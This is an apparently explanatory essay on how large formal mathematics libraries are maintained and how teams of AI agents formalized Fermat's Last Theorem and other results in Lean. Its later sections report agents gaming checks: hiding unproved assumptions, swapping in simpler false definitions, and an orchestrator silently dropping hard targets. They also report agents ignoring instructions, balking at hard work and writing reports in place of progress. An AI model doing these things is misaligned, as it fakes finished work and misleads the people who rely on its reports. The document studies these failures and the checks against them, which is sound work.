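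A finished proof only has to pass the checker, but a library also has to suit people who didn't write it. They look for a lemma by guessing its name, so names should follow a rule. They also want to apply lemmas to cases the author never considered, and a lemma stated only for real numbers doesn't help with complex numbers, even if the same proof would work. Finally, they rely on each definition's interface, the basic facts that let them use it without studying how it works inside.

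Mathlib began in 2017. It grew from 140,000 lines in 2020 to about 2 million in October 2025, when it had 230,000 theorems and 650 contributors (Rothgang 2025, *Growing mathlib*). Its parts are closely connected. In February 2026 it had 308,129 definitions, theorems and other items, with 8.4 million dependencies between them. About half of these link items whose names place them in different groups (Li, Peng and colleagues 2026, *The Network Structure of Mathlib*).

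Lean inserts roughly three quarters of the dependencies automatically, so they don't appear in the text people write. A line such as `a + 0 = a` depends on the definitions behind + and 0 without naming them. Someone who changes a definition therefore can't find everything it affects by searching for its name. They have to recompile the library and see what breaks.

### How a change gets into Mathlib

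Baanen, Ballard and colleagues (2025), in *Growing Mathlib*, describe how the library handles contributions:

1. A contributor opens a pull request, which is a proposed change to the library's files.
2. Software compiles the changed library and runs automatic style checks. It also posts a summary that shows, for example, which lemmas the change renames.
3. Anyone may review the request. About 50 experienced contributors have the title of reviewer, and when one of them approves a change, the maintainers get a notice.
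4. A maintainer gives final approval. A program then merges the change, but only if the whole library still compiles.

Existing maintainers invite new ones, who serve renewable two-year terms, according to the Lean community's *Mathlib maintainers* page. Mathlib had 26 maintainers in October 2025. Reviewers relieve them of some work, since reviewers had approved about a third of recently merged changes before a maintainer did.

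Contributions still need a lot of human review after Lean has checked the proofs, mostly to judge design. Reviewers ask whether a lemma is in the right file, whether it is general enough, and whether its definitions will be convenient for the next person. Baanen and colleagues also value review as a way to teach newcomers, who can propose changes freely because Lean will catch any proof they break.

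Review is slow, however. Mathlib had about 1,500 open pull requests in 2025, many of them waiting for their authors or for other changes. The Mathlib Initiative's *Roadmap* put the number waiting for review at about 300, with a median wait of around two weeks, and called this queue the main limit on the library's growth. Large redesigns can take much longer. One change to a basic notion in topology, which touched 29 files, had spent 75 days in review.

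Software labels each request by subject and assigns a reviewer who has listed that subject as an interest and has time. Rothgang says that naming one person responsible stops everyone from assuming that somebody else will review the request. Assigning reviewers this way also shows which subjects have too few of them.

AI models could help with the queue if they could judge design. *MathlibPR* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2026) tested this on past versions of pull requests, all of which compiled. Maintainers had accepted some of these versions, and the others were later revised or never accepted. OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5.4, recognized 92% of the accepted versions but only 12% of the others, so it approved nearly everything. The test is a bit unfair, because authors sometimes revise or abandon a change for reasons largely unrelated to its quality. Newer models may well do better. Still,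 the result suggests that a model can be good at writing proofs without being good at judging whether they belong in a library.

### Keeping old code working

Contributors constantly rename and reorganize parts of Mathlib, which can break any project that builds on it. When someone renames a lemma, the old name keeps working for several months, and anyone who uses it sees a warning that gives the new one. This practice is called deprecation, and files are handled in a similar way. It lets users spread the work of updating over a period they choose.

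Other problems are easier to prevent than to repair. Mathlib uses dozens of linters, which are programs that look for bad habits in code. Many of them only enforce formatting, so that reviewers don't have to, but some protect against more serious problems:

- **Fragile proofs.** The command `simp` simplifies a statement using thousands of lemmas from across the library. If someone adds a lemma to that collection, `simp` may simplify further than before, and a later step that expected the old result will fail. A linter warns against following `simp` with a step that needs one exact form.
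- **Unneeded assumptions.** If a proof never uses one of the theorem's assumptions, a linter reports it. Removing the assumption gives a more general theorem at no cost.
- **Misleading arithmetic.** In Lean, subtraction on the counting numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. A prototype linter flags such subtractions unless the author has an assumption in place that rules this out. It can therefore catch one kind of unfaithful statement, which the kernel would accept.

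Mathlib also has a good deal of technical debt, which is work put off to save time that makes later work harder. Much of it dates from 2022 and 2023, when the community moved about a million lines of code from Lean 3 to the incompatible Lean 4 in ten months. A translation program did a first pass and volunteers fixed the rest. To keep moving, they left more than 5,000 notes marking places where the translation was awkward. Three people spent much of the first quarter of 2025 clearing these notes, after which about 1,500 remained.

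Every week a script counts the remaining notes and other known debt and posts the totals in the community's chat. Baanen and colleagues admit that this draws attention to the kinds of debt a script can count. The community therefore keeps a separate list, which anyone can add to, of things like unwritten policies and badly organized folders.

Compile time also gets worse unless someone works on it. A Mathlib file uses a median of 1.6% of the material it imports, according to Li and colleagues, but it can't compile until all the files it imports have compiled. Maintainers measure speed after every accepted change, and a program reports any measurement that changes by 5% or more.

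### One change to a basic definition

Some speed problems come from the definitions themselves. A commutative monoid, such as the positive whole numbers, is a set with an associative, commutative multiplication and an identity. The positive whole numbers also have an order that multiplication respects, meaning that a ≤ b implies ac ≤ bc. Mathlib used to have a single definition, `OrderedCommMonoid`, for a set with all of this structure.

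But such definitions multiply. The library had separate ones for monoids in which any two elements can be compared, for ordered groups, and for ordered groups in which any two elements can be compared. Ten algebraic structures and three kinds of order could produce thirty combinations.

This matters because Lean has to infer which structures a set has. Suppose someone tries to apply a fact about commutative monoids to 2-by-2 matrices, whose multiplication isn't commutative. Every ordered commutative monoid is a commutative monoid, so Lean would check whether the matrices form an ordered commutative monoid, then whether they form an ordered commutative group, and so on. The search fails only after Lean has tried every route. Failed searches are common because many proof commands try one strategy and move on to another when it doesn't work.

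Yuyang Zhao split the combined definitions into parts. Where a theorem used to assume

`[OrderedCommMonoid M]`

it now assumes

`[CommMonoid M] [PartialOrder M] [IsOrderedMonoid M]`

The last part requires only that the multiplication respect the order. Replacing `CommMonoid` with `CommGroup` and keeping the rest gives an ordered group. Lean can now search for the algebra and the order separately, and if one search fails, it can skip the others.

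The theorems mean the same as before, but the change required edits far beyond the definition. Every statement that assumed the old structure needed the longer list, and anyone who had declared their own set an ordered monoid had to supply the parts separately. The change cut the time Lean spent searching for structures by 20% and made the whole library compile 6% faster. Anne Baanen's similar change to the definitions behind structure-preserving functions cut the computation needed to build Mathlib by 19%.

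The original definition kept statements short and was a reasonable choice under Lean 3, but it became a burden as the library grew and the language changed. Gonthier's team chose its definitions carefully for one theorem, but a library that keeps growing will probably have to revisit even good choices.

### The Archive of Formal Proofs

Isabelle, the proof assistant behind seL4, has a much more permissive library, the Archive of Formal Proofs, which Tobias Nipkow and Gerwin Klein founded in 2004. It is organized like a journal. Authors submit separate entries, which can build on others but don't have to fit a common design. By 2026 it had 1,024 entries from 607 authors and about 5.4 million lines, according to its *Statistics* page.

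In *The Archive of Formal Proofs*, Eberl describes the review process from an editor's point of view. One of eight editors usually reviews a submission alone, in a few days to several weeks. The entry should do what its authors claim, contain more than trivialities, and follow the style rules. It doesn't need to be new or elegant. Eberl adds that the editors lack the time and expertise to guarantee even that an entry formalizes what its authors say it does.

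The archive does guarantee that entries keep working. Its servers recheck nearly all of them whenever someone changes Isabelle's own libraries or the archive, and whoever breaks an entry has to repair it, usually within a week or two. The Archive of Formal Proofs' *Entry Submission* requires authors to agree to maintain their entries or find someone who will. Eberl thinks it is unrealistic to expect authors to keep up with Isabelle indefinitely, so in practice much of the work falls on the people who make the changes.

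That service is valuable because proofs outside the archive quickly stop working unless a company or a large research group maintains them. Eberl gives Avigad's formal proof of the prime number theorem as a sad example. But the service also means that a small improvement to Isabelle's libraries can break many entries at once, which may discourage such improvements.

Duplication is the other problem. Most entries are not used by any other entry, and even the most popular one is used by only 26. People who formalize something new usually find some basic lemmas missing and prove them in their own entry. The next person who needs those lemmas must either import an unrelated entry or prove them again. General facts about multivariate polynomials are scattered over half a dozen entries about other subjects. Eberl calls this "bad, but not bad enough for anyone to actually clean up the mess".

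### The Stacks Project

People can also run a well-organized library without formal proofs. The Stacks Project is an online textbook of algebraic geometry that Johan de Jong, a mathematician at Columbia University, started in the 2000s. By early 2022 it had 7,300 pages.

De Jong wanted to rearrange chapters without breaking other people's references to them. The Stacks Project's *The tags system* explains his solution, which Cathy O'Neil suggested. Every result gets a permanent four-character tag of letters and digits. A lemma with the tag 03PT may move to another chapter and get a new number, but 03PT will always lead to it. Flyspeck's seven-letter codes served the same purpose for one proof. Mathlib has no such tags for its lemmas, so it relies on deprecation when names change.

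The project also has strict rules about dependencies. In an interview in mathbabe's *The Stacks Project gets ever awesomer with new viz* (2013), de Jong explains that every result has a proof, and that each proof refers explicitly to the results it uses, which must come earlier in the text. This rules out the kind of circular argument that worried Solomon, at least if authors cite everything they use. Software turns the references into dependency graphs. The largest one in the Stacks Project's *Statistics* contains 6,818 tagged items, and about a third of all tagged items rely, directly or indirectly, on a single result.

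These graphs show only what authors chose to cite, and no program checks whether the cited results are enough. De Jong used to give a T-shirt to anyone who found a mathematical mistake, and by July 2013 he had run out.

More than 650 people have contributed, but de Jong is the only editor. *This Wikipedia of Algebraic Geometry Will Forever Be Incomplete. That’s the Point* (Martineau, 2022) quotes a colleague as saying that de Jong "reads every line that goes in". This keeps the voice consistent and the standards high, but it also makes the whole project depend on one person, who has time for it because tenure frees him from having to publish papers. He was still going through readers' comments and posting new versions in 2026.

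### Strict review or easy entry

| | Mathlib | Archive of Formal Proofs | Stacks Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who accepts material | 26 maintainers, with help from reviewers | 8 editors, usually one per entry | One editor |
| What they mainly judge | Fit with the rest of the library | Honesty, substance and style | Correctness, exposition and fit |
| How references survive changes | Old names work for several months | Authors should mostly add, not alter | Permanent tags |
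| Main cost | A long review queue | Duplicated and scattered material | Dependence on one person |

Mathlib grew about fourteenfold between 2020 and 2025 despite its strictness. It also allows changes like Zhao's, because one team can alter a definition and everything that relies on it, while nobody has that authority over a thousand separate entries.

But strict review leaves a lot of useful work outside Mathlib, where other projects can't easily use it. The entropy lemmas from Tao's 2023 project are one example. Each outside project chooses when to move to a newer version of Mathlib, and the Mathlib Initiative reports that this has made it impossible for one library to build on several such projects at once. In the Isabelle archive, all entries work with the same version of Isabelle, so people can combine them.

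The archive also has a restricted side. It depends on a core of about 900,000 lines that ships with Isabelle, and only about 15 people can change that core. A library can control its core strictly and still let people add work around it easily, provided that someone keeps testing the added work. Lean's developers seem to be moving in this direction, with plans for software that tests how a change affects downstream projects.

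The archive's rule about updates could be a problem for safety theory. Authors are expected to submit mature entries, and later to add material without making major changes to what exists. Someone who needs a very different definition submits a new entry. If the debate theorem had gone through such a system, the flawed notion of stability might have stayed in one entry while the corrected notion appeared in another, and later authors could have built on either. In a field whose definitions are still changing, it is probably worth paying for maintainers who can replace a definition everywhere.

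### Who pays for upkeep

Universities indirectly pay for much of Mathlib, because many of its maintainers are academics who look after it alongside teaching and research. Of the 28 people on the maintainers' page in 2026, 18 worked only at universities or research institutes. Five worked for the Mathlib Initiative, three for the Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO), and two for AI companies.

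Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, and Sebastian Ullrich founded the Lean FRO in July 2023. This nonprofit develops the language itself, and its funders include the Simons and Sloan foundations. Mathlib benefits directly from this work. De Moura (2026) reports in *The State of Lean* that the memory needed to open all of Mathlib fell from 6 to 3 gigabytes during 2025. One of the year's largest speed gains, though, came from an outside contributor, Jovan Gerbscheid, who cut the computation needed to build Mathlib by 8.1%.

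In July 2025 Alex Gerko, the founder of the trading firm XTX Markets, gave $10 million to the Lean FRO and Mathlib (Renaissance Philanthropy, *Lean FRO and Mathlib receive $10M from XTX Markets Founder Alex Gerko*). The Lean FRO is spending its half over three years on a team of five engineers who make Lean easier to use. The other half funded the creation of the Mathlib Initiative, whose staff review pull requests, write documentation and build tools. The Initiative aims to answer 90% of review requests within a week by September 2026. The Lean FRO later received its largest donation, from Amazon, and now also runs a separate library for mathematics written by AI.

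Hiring paid staff raised the question of who would control Mathlib. The maintainers still decide what goes into it, and the Initiative's job is to support them. In *Mathlib initiative announcement discussion* (2025), a chat thread that Massot started, Chris Hughes worried that outsiders would miss this distinction because the Initiative would be the only legal entity with Mathlib in its name. Massot was glad that an existing charity would handle payroll and hiring, which he said nobody in the community was competent or willing to do.

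The Isabelle archive has no comparable support. Two of its leading figures, Nipkow and Larry Paulson, have retired, and the Munich group that hosts its servers is due to close. Eberl suggests a nonprofit funded by companies that use Isabelle, but as of 2025 nobody had worked out the details.

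## 2025 to 2026: teams of AI agents formalize Fermat's Last Theorem and the classification

AI agents wrote the largest formal proofs of 2026 outside these libraries, usually with dozens of agents working at a time and once with a thousand. An agent writes Lean much faster than a person does, but it can work with only a limited amount of text at once, and it can learn what other agents have done only from a shared record. Without that record, a team of agents can write a lot of code and make very little progress.

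### The first attempts at Fermat

Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher whose group at Columbia University builds formalization tools, wanted to see how far the company's model, Claude, could get in formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem. Several early attempts failed. Anthropic reports that the agents had some early success but soon lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. According to Chen and colleagues, the agents duplicated work and lost track of which results relied on which. The failed attempts still supplied about 7% of the final proof, not counting boilerplate.

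In the open projects, volunteers filled in placeholders in shared files. Chen and colleagues give two reasons why this works badly for large teams of agents. First, when someone changes a proof in a shared file, Lean recompiles every file that relies on it, even if the statement stays the same. Second, agents who edit the same files interfere with one another. Git, which tracks and merges changes to files, makes this manageable, but then somebody has to review and merge every change, and the changes pile up in a queue.

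### Prove2Me keeps statements apart from proofs

Peng's group and its collaborators built a platform, Prove2Me, that avoids both problems by storing a theorem's statement and its proof in separate files. DAPLab (2026), the group's lab at Columbia, describes the key idea as one tree of statements linked by Lean proofs. The work goes like this:

1. An agent posts a statement in Lean, ending in `sorry`, together with a description in ordinary language. After that, nobody can edit the statement.
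2. Any agent can submit a proof in a file of its own. The platform accepts it only if it proves exactly the posted statement. An agent can also submit a disproof, which is a proof that the statement is false.
3. If a theorem is too hard to prove in one go, an agent can submit a "proof-sketch". This is a complete Lean proof that relies on other statements on the platform, including some that nobody has proved yet.
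4. Those unproved statements become open tasks. When agents have proved all of them, the platform marks the original theorem as proved.

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with the sensitivity conjecture, which Hao Huang proved in 2019. The corners of an n-dimensional cube correspond to strings of n bits, and two corners are neighbors if their strings differ in one place. Huang showed that in any collection of more than half the corners, at least one corner has √n or more neighbors in the collection. On a square, where n is 2, any three corners include one that is next to both of the others, so it has 2 neighbors, which is more than √2.

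The proof uses the eigenvalues of a matrix, which are the factors by which it stretches certain vectors. It combines three lemmas:

- A certain matrix of 0s, 1s and −1s that describes the cube has 2ⁿ eigenvalues. Half of them equal √n and half equal −√n.
- If someone deletes d rows of a symmetric matrix and the matching columns, the largest eigenvalue of what remains is at least as big as the original matrix's eigenvalue number d + 1, counting down from the largest.
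- In a graph that such a matrix describes, some corner has at least as many neighbors as the largest eigenvalue.

Keeping 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 corners means deleting 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 rows. By the second lemma, the largest remaining eigenvalue is at least the 2ⁿ⁻¹-th largest original eigenvalue. That eigenvalue is √n, because half of the original eigenvalues equal √n. The third lemma then gives a corner with at least √n neighbors. The proof-sketch on Prove2Me contains only this argument and a small lemma that connects the matrix to the cube. An agent can prove the lemma about deleted rows without downloading or compiling anything about cubes.

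Because statements never change, a correct proof-sketch stays correct whatever other agents do, but nobody can repair a bad statement in place. In the sensitivity project, one agent's sketch relied on a statement that lacked a condition for a boundary case, and another agent disproved it. The first agent posted a corrected version, and the agents finished that branch of the proof from there. The fix took little work because little else depended on the bad statement. Mathlib's maintainers can replace a definition everywhere at once, which would be more useful if thousands of theorems relied on it.

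The ordinary-language descriptions make the collection searchable. Agents have instructions to search it before they post, and contributors earn credit when other proofs import their statements. Projects also have "milestones", which are the main lemmas of the source text in order, each with one official Lean version. Without them, several agents might formalize the same lemma in incompatible ways and be unable to use each other's work.

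For a public project, a person called the captain has to confirm the goal, the definitions and the milestones one by one. The captain doesn't need to read Lean, because a separate agent, which sees the Lean code but not the source, translates the code into ordinary mathematics for the captain to compare with the source. Agents can add other lemmas freely, since a poor choice of lemma wastes effort but cannot make Lean accept a false theorem.

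### Eleven days in August

The successful Fermat run began early on August 7, 2026. The agents followed a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof. A counterexample to the theorem would define an unusual curve, called the Frey curve. Wiles's methods tie this curve to a particular kind of function. A theorem of Kenneth Ribet then implies that there is a second function, of a kind that does not exist, so there can be no counterexample. Each of these steps relies on decades of earlier number theory, most of which nobody had formalized.

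According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote no mathematics during the run, and no Lean apart from the one-line goal. Peng occasionally suggested priorities, such as finishing Mazur's theorem soon. The agents wrote the intermediate statements, checked one another's statements, and proved them. They built on earlier human work, using Mathlib and adapting 106 files from Buzzard's project at Imperial College and from another formalization of part of the theorem.

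Before anyone worked on a statement, other agents usually checked that it was true as written, which caught several false ones early. The check takes little time compared with the day that several agents might otherwise spend on a false lemma. Agents also corrected one another's plans. On day 4, one agent noticed that the proof of a lemma another had marked as a few days' work needed Ribet's theorem, which the shared plan listed as months of work.

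The agents were much better at working out which results depended on others than at estimating how long the proofs would take. On the morning of day 5, the plan still allowed one to three weeks for the rest of the argument for Mazur's theorem, and they finished it that evening. They finished Ribet's theorem, and with it the whole proof, about a week after an agent had noted an estimate of months. An organization that uses agents' forecasts to decide which theorems to attempt could rule out a lot of feasible work.

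The proof was complete on August 17. It had 13 million lines, more than five times the size of Mathlib, and the agents had written about six billion output tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). The final theorem uses 29,511 of the roughly 30,300 theorems that the agents proved on the platform. The proof files also contain about 533,000 smaller lemmas that never appeared in the shared graph. The graph therefore listed only about one result in twenty, and agents could ignore the smaller lemmas in a proof unless they were working on it.

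Anthropic attributes the success to the switch to Prove2Me. Agents could use the graph to decide what to prove next, Lean compiled faster, and search helped agents reuse results and find a simpler route. That explanation fits how the early attempts failed, but it rests on a before-and-after comparison, and the people running the project may also have learned from those failures in other ways.

### A thousand agents in November

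Anthropic later repeated the proof without Prove2Me. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes a team of one lead agent and 999 helpers. The lead was told to split up the problem and assign the parts, and the helpers were told to expect work from the lead and ask if a task was unclear. The agents got no other instructions on how to organize themselves, and no researcher steered them, though software sent the lead 19 reminders of the time left, with encouragement to keep going.

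Each agent had its own virtual machine and its own Git branch, and submitted finished proofs to a shared main branch, where a program graded them. The agents claimed tasks, left notes and recorded finished work in a shared Postgres database, which can handle many users writing to it at once. They needed separate machines because a single shared machine reached its limits at about 100 agents. More than half of the runs of that size had to stop or restart when memory, disk space or processing power ran out.

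The team finished in 28.7 hours, about nine times as fast as the August team. It used a third as many output tokens and wrote a proof one-seventh as long, which would be a little under two million lines.

This is the nearest thing to a comparison between two ways of organizing a very large proof, but too much changed between the runs to isolate a cause:

- **The model.** The August agents ran on an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1, and the November agents on an early version of Fable 5.2.
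- **The tools.** A database and Git replaced Prove2Me, and the agents had separate machines.
- **The size of the team.** It grew from dozens of agents to a thousand, which could account for much of the gain in speed, though not for the saving in tokens.
- **The starting material.** The November agents received 60 statements to prove (the final theorem and 59 milestones), the definitions those statements use, a one-sentence sketch of the classical route, and 47 lemmas with proofs from the August run.

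The starting material probably helped a lot. A single lemma can rest on thousands of others, so the 47 lemmas could represent a lot of work even though they are few compared with the 29,511 theorems. The 60 statements and their definitions may have saved even more, because the November team inherited definitions that the August agents had to find by trial and error.

The rerun shows that a strong enough model can finish a proof of this size with ordinary software tools, once someone has settled the definitions and main steps. It does not show that Prove2Me was unnecessary in August. The thousand agents still had a reliable common record of who was doing what, which the first attempts seem to have lacked.

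### Axiom's plan for the classification

Axiom opened a chat channel for its project on October 1, 2026, and its staff divided the classification into 108 milestones and about 380 tasks. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, shows the initial plan that Axiom gave the agents. That plan drew on 139 papers and books, while the finished project lists 715. Much of the increase probably came from following citations to results missing from the plan.

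The first agents started on October 2, taking tasks from the GitHub issue tracker. Some split theorems into parts, while others searched for existing results, wrote proofs, reviewed statements or merged code. An agent that needed an unproved result could pass it to another agent as a new task. The agents ran on a changing mixture of models that Axiom has not named. They built on about 1.2 million lines from an earlier project, Qiuzhen-CFSG.

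In the first days, agents often proved something other than the theorem the project needed. For example, an agent trying to prove that there is no largest prime might get stuck on the lemma that every number above 1 has a prime factor. It can add the lemma as an assumption and prove only that *if* the lemma holds, there is no largest prime. Lean accepts this, and no `sorry` marks the missing proof of the lemma. 机器之心 reports that Axiom had to delete tens of thousands of lines that rested on such assumptions.

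A proof-sketch on Prove2Me also relies on unproved results, but the graph lists them as open work. Nor can an agent add an assumption to its target unnoticed, because the platform would reject a proof of a different statement. Axiom's experience suggests that projects should build in this kind of check before the agents start.

Compilation was the next obstacle. A change to a basic theorem could force Lean to recheck everything that relied on it, and the agents made changes faster than Lean could check them. According to 虎嗅网, Axiom's engineers had to rebuild part of their infrastructure during the run. They added a distributed cache so that agents could reuse files Lean had already checked.

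On October 10 the agents finished proving that the Monster is simple. Three days later the project nearly stalled. Dozens of agents wrote code all day, but the team completed only one milestone task. The remaining theorems contained many smaller unsolved problems, and the agents couldn't tell how much of a theorem they had covered or how far they were from finishing. Axiom divided the work into smaller, clearer tasks and required agents to explain how the results would combine to prove the theorem.

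The second requirement matters as much as the first. A list of small lemmas can look like steady progress even if together they don't imply the theorem. On Prove2Me, the proof sketch comes first and Lean checks it, so agents know from the start that the lemmas, if true, are sufficient. An agent's written explanation is weaker evidence, but it gives somebody the chance to notice a gap.

The 24-day run produced 43.1 million lines with 2.05 million definitions, theorems and other items. It appears to have used far more human labor than the Fermat runs. Cureton and colleagues credit 31 people, 8 for mathematics and 26 for engineering, with some in both groups. If all 31 had worked every day of the run, the total would be about two person-years. The mathematicians dealt with the main obstacles, including the errors in the published proof. Nine days after the classification appeared, Axiom's *The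 Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* announced another 16 million lines.

### Thirty thousand agent runs on one textbook

Anthropic and Axiom were trying to finish proofs, not to find out which arrangement of agents works best. Two papers by researchers at Meta and several universities are more informative about that, although they cover textbooks and older models.

In *Automatic Textbook Formalization*, Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues (2026) had agents formalize a graduate textbook on algebraic combinatorics, with more than 500 pages and 340 target definitions and theorems. "Sketcher" agents turned each chapter into Lean statements with placeholders, and "provers" filled them in. Two reviewers read every proposed change. One compared it with the book, and the other judged the code. "Maintainers" worked on problems that other agents had recorded in a folder of short text files. The agents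 finished all 340 targets in a week, in about 30,000 runs that cost around $100,000.

Definitions caused the worst trouble. Agents working on three chapters each defined the same kind of partition (a way of writing a number as a sum). When someone noticed, an agent wrote a fourth, shared version. Two chapters eventually adopted it, but the third had 8,000 lines that relied on its own definition, so the agents proved that definition equivalent to the shared one and kept both. Part of the job of Mathlib's reviewers is to prevent such duplication.

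In another case, two groups of agents each defined the same operation on tables of numbers, one that the book takes five pages to explain, and both definitions were wrong. Provers proved the lemmas that held for the wrong definitions. When a lemma was false, they left comments and even counterexamples but did not track down the cause. Gloeckle and colleagues suspect they made this worse by instructing provers to concentrate on making progress and reviewers to protect existing code.

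Agents also strayed from their tasks. The book mentions a formula for counting domino tilings without proving it, and agents started to develop the theory behind it despite instructions not to. The queue for merging changes caused further waste. By the time an agent's work reached the front, other changes had often made it incompatible. Agents that gave up then filed new issues, which launched more agents and made the queue longer.

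Stricter rules also caused problems. When agents had to document exactly what was blocking them, some became what Gloeckle and colleagues call "LLM bureaucrats", writing reports on why they could not proceed. With looser rules, agents showed more initiative but duplicated more code. The researchers recommend giving agents more freedom early in a project and tightening the rules toward the end, based on watching and adjusting a single run. But their worst problems came from definitions that agents wrote independently near the start, so early freedom seems safer for proofs than for definitions.

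### Removing one part at a time

The team's next system added the dependency tracking that the first one lacked. Rammal, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale*, describe an "orchestrator" agent that reads a textbook and writes a graph of tasks. Workers take tasks whose prerequisites are ready, and reviewers inspect the results. When a task fails, a "trace analyzer" records the lessons, which the next worker must read. After each accepted change, a "supervisor" checks whether the book's theorems are present, faithfully stated and fully proved. If they aren't, other agents create specific repair tasks.

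The researchers tested the system on a small textbook with 39 targets, removing one of the system's components at a time. Each version had three workers per task, the same model (Claude Opus 4.6) and a budget of 600 million tokens.

| Version | Targets completed |
|---|---|
| Full system | 77% |
| The orchestrator plans once and never revises the plan | 64% |
| No trace analyzer | 57% |
| No supervisor | 51% |

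Every component helped, and removing the check on finished work hurt performance the most. The version with a fixed plan was the most efficient for about the first 100 million tokens, but then got stuck on difficult targets. Similarly, Axiom's plan worked well for ten days but stopped working once mostly hard problems remained.

With 39 targets, the gap between 51% and 57% is about two theorems, so the ranking of the components is less certain than their value. The choice of model made a bigger difference than any component. In a separate test with one worker per task and 1.2 billion tokens, the system completed 92% of the targets with Claude Opus 4.6 and 46% with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

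The researchers also let several workers race on the same task, keeping the first result that passed every check. After four hours, teams with three or five workers per task had completed 62% to 68% of the targets, compared with 44% for teams with one. At least early on, they also completed more for the same number of tokens, even though the other workers' attempts were thrown away. Rammal and colleagues think racing on easy tasks avoids long, unproductive attempts by a single worker. In FormaTheoria, the Tsinghua project on the classification, agents instead worked on independent tasks at the same time but made changes that could affect the whole project one at a time. 韩 reports that this was 4.2 times as fast as working without parallelism.

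Rammal and colleagues then ran their system on 26 textbooks and completed 2,855 of 4,007 targets, or 71%. The results depended heavily on the subject. The system completed 175 of 177 targets in a real analysis book, using 0.6 billion tokens. It completed only 74 of 185 in a book on Lie groups, using 45 billion tokens, a quarter of the total. The hardest targets often needed background theory that neither Mathlib nor the book developed. Agents tended to resist building such theory, saying it was too difficult.

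Some agents cheated instead. They hid unproved assumptions deep in the code, or replaced the definition of a complicated object, such as a manifold, with a much simpler one that made the theorems easy to prove. A false definition could then affect everything built on it. Stricter review reduced the cheating, but workers also found subtler ways to hide it. Over a long run, the orchestrator's plans became vaguer, and it sometimes stopped assigning difficult targets without reporting this. The remedy was to give specific questions to new agents with no history. An organization that leaves one agent in charge for weeks should therefore expect to need outside checks on that agent's plans.

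### What the runs cost

These projects are hard to compare on price. The combinatorics textbook cost roughly $100,000, of which about $14,000 was for 561 million output tokens and the rest was for the text that agents read. At the same rates, the output of the August Fermat run would have cost around $150,000, and the whole run about $1 million if reading made up the same share. That total is only a guess at the scale, because Anthropic used an internal model and the cost of reading depends on how often agents reload the same text.

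Smaller projects can be very cheap. Chen and colleagues report that contributors to Prove2Me formalized a textbook on bandit algorithms, which are methods for learning by trial and error, in 13 days. The contributors used six agents and two consumer subscriptions, which cost about $400. They produced 151,000 lines, slightly more than the $100,000 combinatorics project did. The two projects' costs aren't directly comparable, because flat-rate subscriptions don't reflect the cost of computing, the books differ in difficulty, and the newer project had better models. Chen and colleagues say they cannot separate the effect of the model from that of the platform with their data. Separating them would require running the same model on the same theorem with and without Prove2Me.

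| | Combinatorics textbook | 26 textbooks | Fermat, August | Fermat, November | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human input | A handful of interventions to fix the system and refocus agents | From none to a few messages a day | The goal theorem and occasional priorities | 60 statements, their definitions and 47 lemmas at the start, then none | A detailed plan, daily direction by staff and advice from experts |
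| Unit of work | An unproved theorem or a recorded problem | A task for one definition or theorem | One theorem statement | A part of the proof, assigned by the lead | A task on GitHub, later split into smaller ones |
| Record of dependencies | Informal notes | A graph of tasks | A graph of statements | Tasks and notes in a database | The initial plan, then links between tasks |
| Time | 1 week | About 1 week per book | 11 days | 28.7 hours | 24 days |
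| Lines of Lean | 130,000 | 484,000 | 13 million | Just under 2 million | 43.1 million |
| Cost | About $100,000 | 183 billion tokens, mostly read rather than written | About 6 billion output tokens | About 2 billion output tokens | Dozens of agents and up to 31 staff for 24 days |

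## 2026: deciding that a machine-written proof is finished

Nobody will read 13 million lines of Lean, so people need another way to decide whether to believe a proof of that size. On November 12, 2026, Buzzard used his blog, Xena, to propose four questions to ask about any Lean proof, especially an AI-generated one. Nine days later the Lean community used them to certify a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

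| Question | Who or what can answer it |
|---|---|
| 1. Does the Lean statement match the theorem as people understand it? | Someone who knows both Lean and the subject |
| 2. Does the code compile? | Anyone with a large enough computer |
| 3. Does the code prove that exact statement? | A program that compares statements |
| 4. Is the proof valid? | Kernels, preferably several written independently |

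### What it takes to answer them

The first question can take seconds or weeks, depending on how many definitions the reader has to study.

A large proof can be too big to compile on an ordinary computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its Fermat proof, his machine quickly ran out of memory. He told the company that he could make no claims about the proof until he saw it compile, and it gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He ran the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment, because AI-generated code could in theory delete his files. An older checklist, the Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, requires the build to include the file that contains the main theorem, which is easy to overlook.

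Code can also compile and prove something other than the intended theorem, as Axiom's agents found in their first days on the classification. Lean has a tool called comparator for this. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains how to use it:

1. Someone trustworthy writes a "challenge" file, which states the theorem and has `sorry` where the proof should go. Everything the file imports must be trustworthy too.
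2. The prover, who may be a stranger or an AI, submits a "solution" file that contains the same theorem with a proof.
3. Comparator builds the solution in a sandbox and exports the proof as plain data.
4. It then checks that the two statements match exactly, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that every chosen kernel accepts it.

The match has to extend to every definition behind the statement. If the challenge is Euclid's theorem and the solution uses its own definition of "prime", the comparison fails even though the two theorems look identical. Flyspeck's fingerprints served a similar purpose. The check on axioms, the statements Lean accepts without proof, finds gaps. Lean has three standard axioms and treats `sorry` as an extra one, so a missing proof anywhere in the project shows up in the list of axioms.

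The manual groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberately misleading ones and recommends comparator for both. That seems sensible, since the check is automatic and nobody has to decide how far to trust a particular model. According to Lean's website, Anthropic's results on the zeta function passed comparator in August 2026, three months before the Riemann proof.

Comparator also lets an organization finish its human review before any proof exists. For lean-eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard*, people carefully review each new problem, and comparator then checks the solutions without further human involvement.

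### The Riemann hypothesis in a day

The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, which takes a complex number s. When the real part of s is greater than 1,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

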